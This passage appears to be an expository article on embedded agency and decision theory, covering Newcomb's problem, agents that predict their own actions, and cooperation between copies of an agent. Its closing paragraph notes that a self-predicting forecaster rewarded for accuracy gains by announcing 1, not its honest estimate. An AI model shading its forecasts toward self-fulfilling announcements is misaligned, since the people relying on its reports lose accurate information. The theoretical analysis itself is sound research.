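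One example from Bell and colleagues is a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. A closed box contains 10 if a predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The agent may also take an open box containing 5. If the predictor's expectation is held fixed, taking both boxes always earns 5 more. But an agent that always takes only the closed box earns 10 each time, while one that always takes both earns 5. Bell and colleagues prove that standard learning algorithms that keep exploring can settle only on a policy whose actions are best when the environment's response to that policy is held fixed. Here that policy is to take both boxes, which corresponds to a forecast that is stable but not optimal.

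In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Alexander Meulemans, Rajai Nasser and colleagues, November 2025), the agent predicts its own actions as well as its percepts. Its hypotheses are *universes*, which produce both. The whole history, a₁e₁a₂e₂…, is therefore a single sequence to predict, and the agent treats its own choices as evidence about the rest of the world.

This matters most when an agent meets others like itself. Suppose that two copies of an agent each choose whether to cooperate. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it earns 0 and the other earns 5. Defecting earns more whatever the other copy does. But if an agent believes that its copy will make the same choice with probability 0.9, it expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 from defecting, so it cooperates. Philosophers call this *evidential decision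 theory*, because the agent treats its own action as evidence about the world when it works out which action has the best expected outcome. Under causal decision theory, which counts only an action's effects, the agent would defect.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the true universe has positive weight in the mixture, the agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities, even if other agents keep learning and changing. The true universe is hard to include because it contains the agent itself and perhaps other agents that are predicting that agent. The paper solves this with reflective oracles, which make it possible to build a mixture that covers all computable universes and the agents that use the mixture.

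They also prove that a Solomonoff prior over universes always makes an agent's policy informative about its environment. A program for a universe with two similar agents can describe their common features once and use the description twice, so it is shorter than a program for two unrelated agents and has more weight. The preference for short programs therefore leads an agent to infer the choices of similar agents from its own, without a separate assumption.

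The main result about behaviour is that these agents converge to approximate *subjective embedded equilibria*, in which each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices relate to those of others. These beliefs can still be wrong about actions the agent never takes, so the result does not rule out the kind of failure that a dogmatic prior causes in AIXI. Self-prediction also does not make a forecaster honest. An agent of this kind that is rewarded for accuracy and knows that p = 0.1 + 0.8q still does better by announcing 1 than by announcing 0.5.
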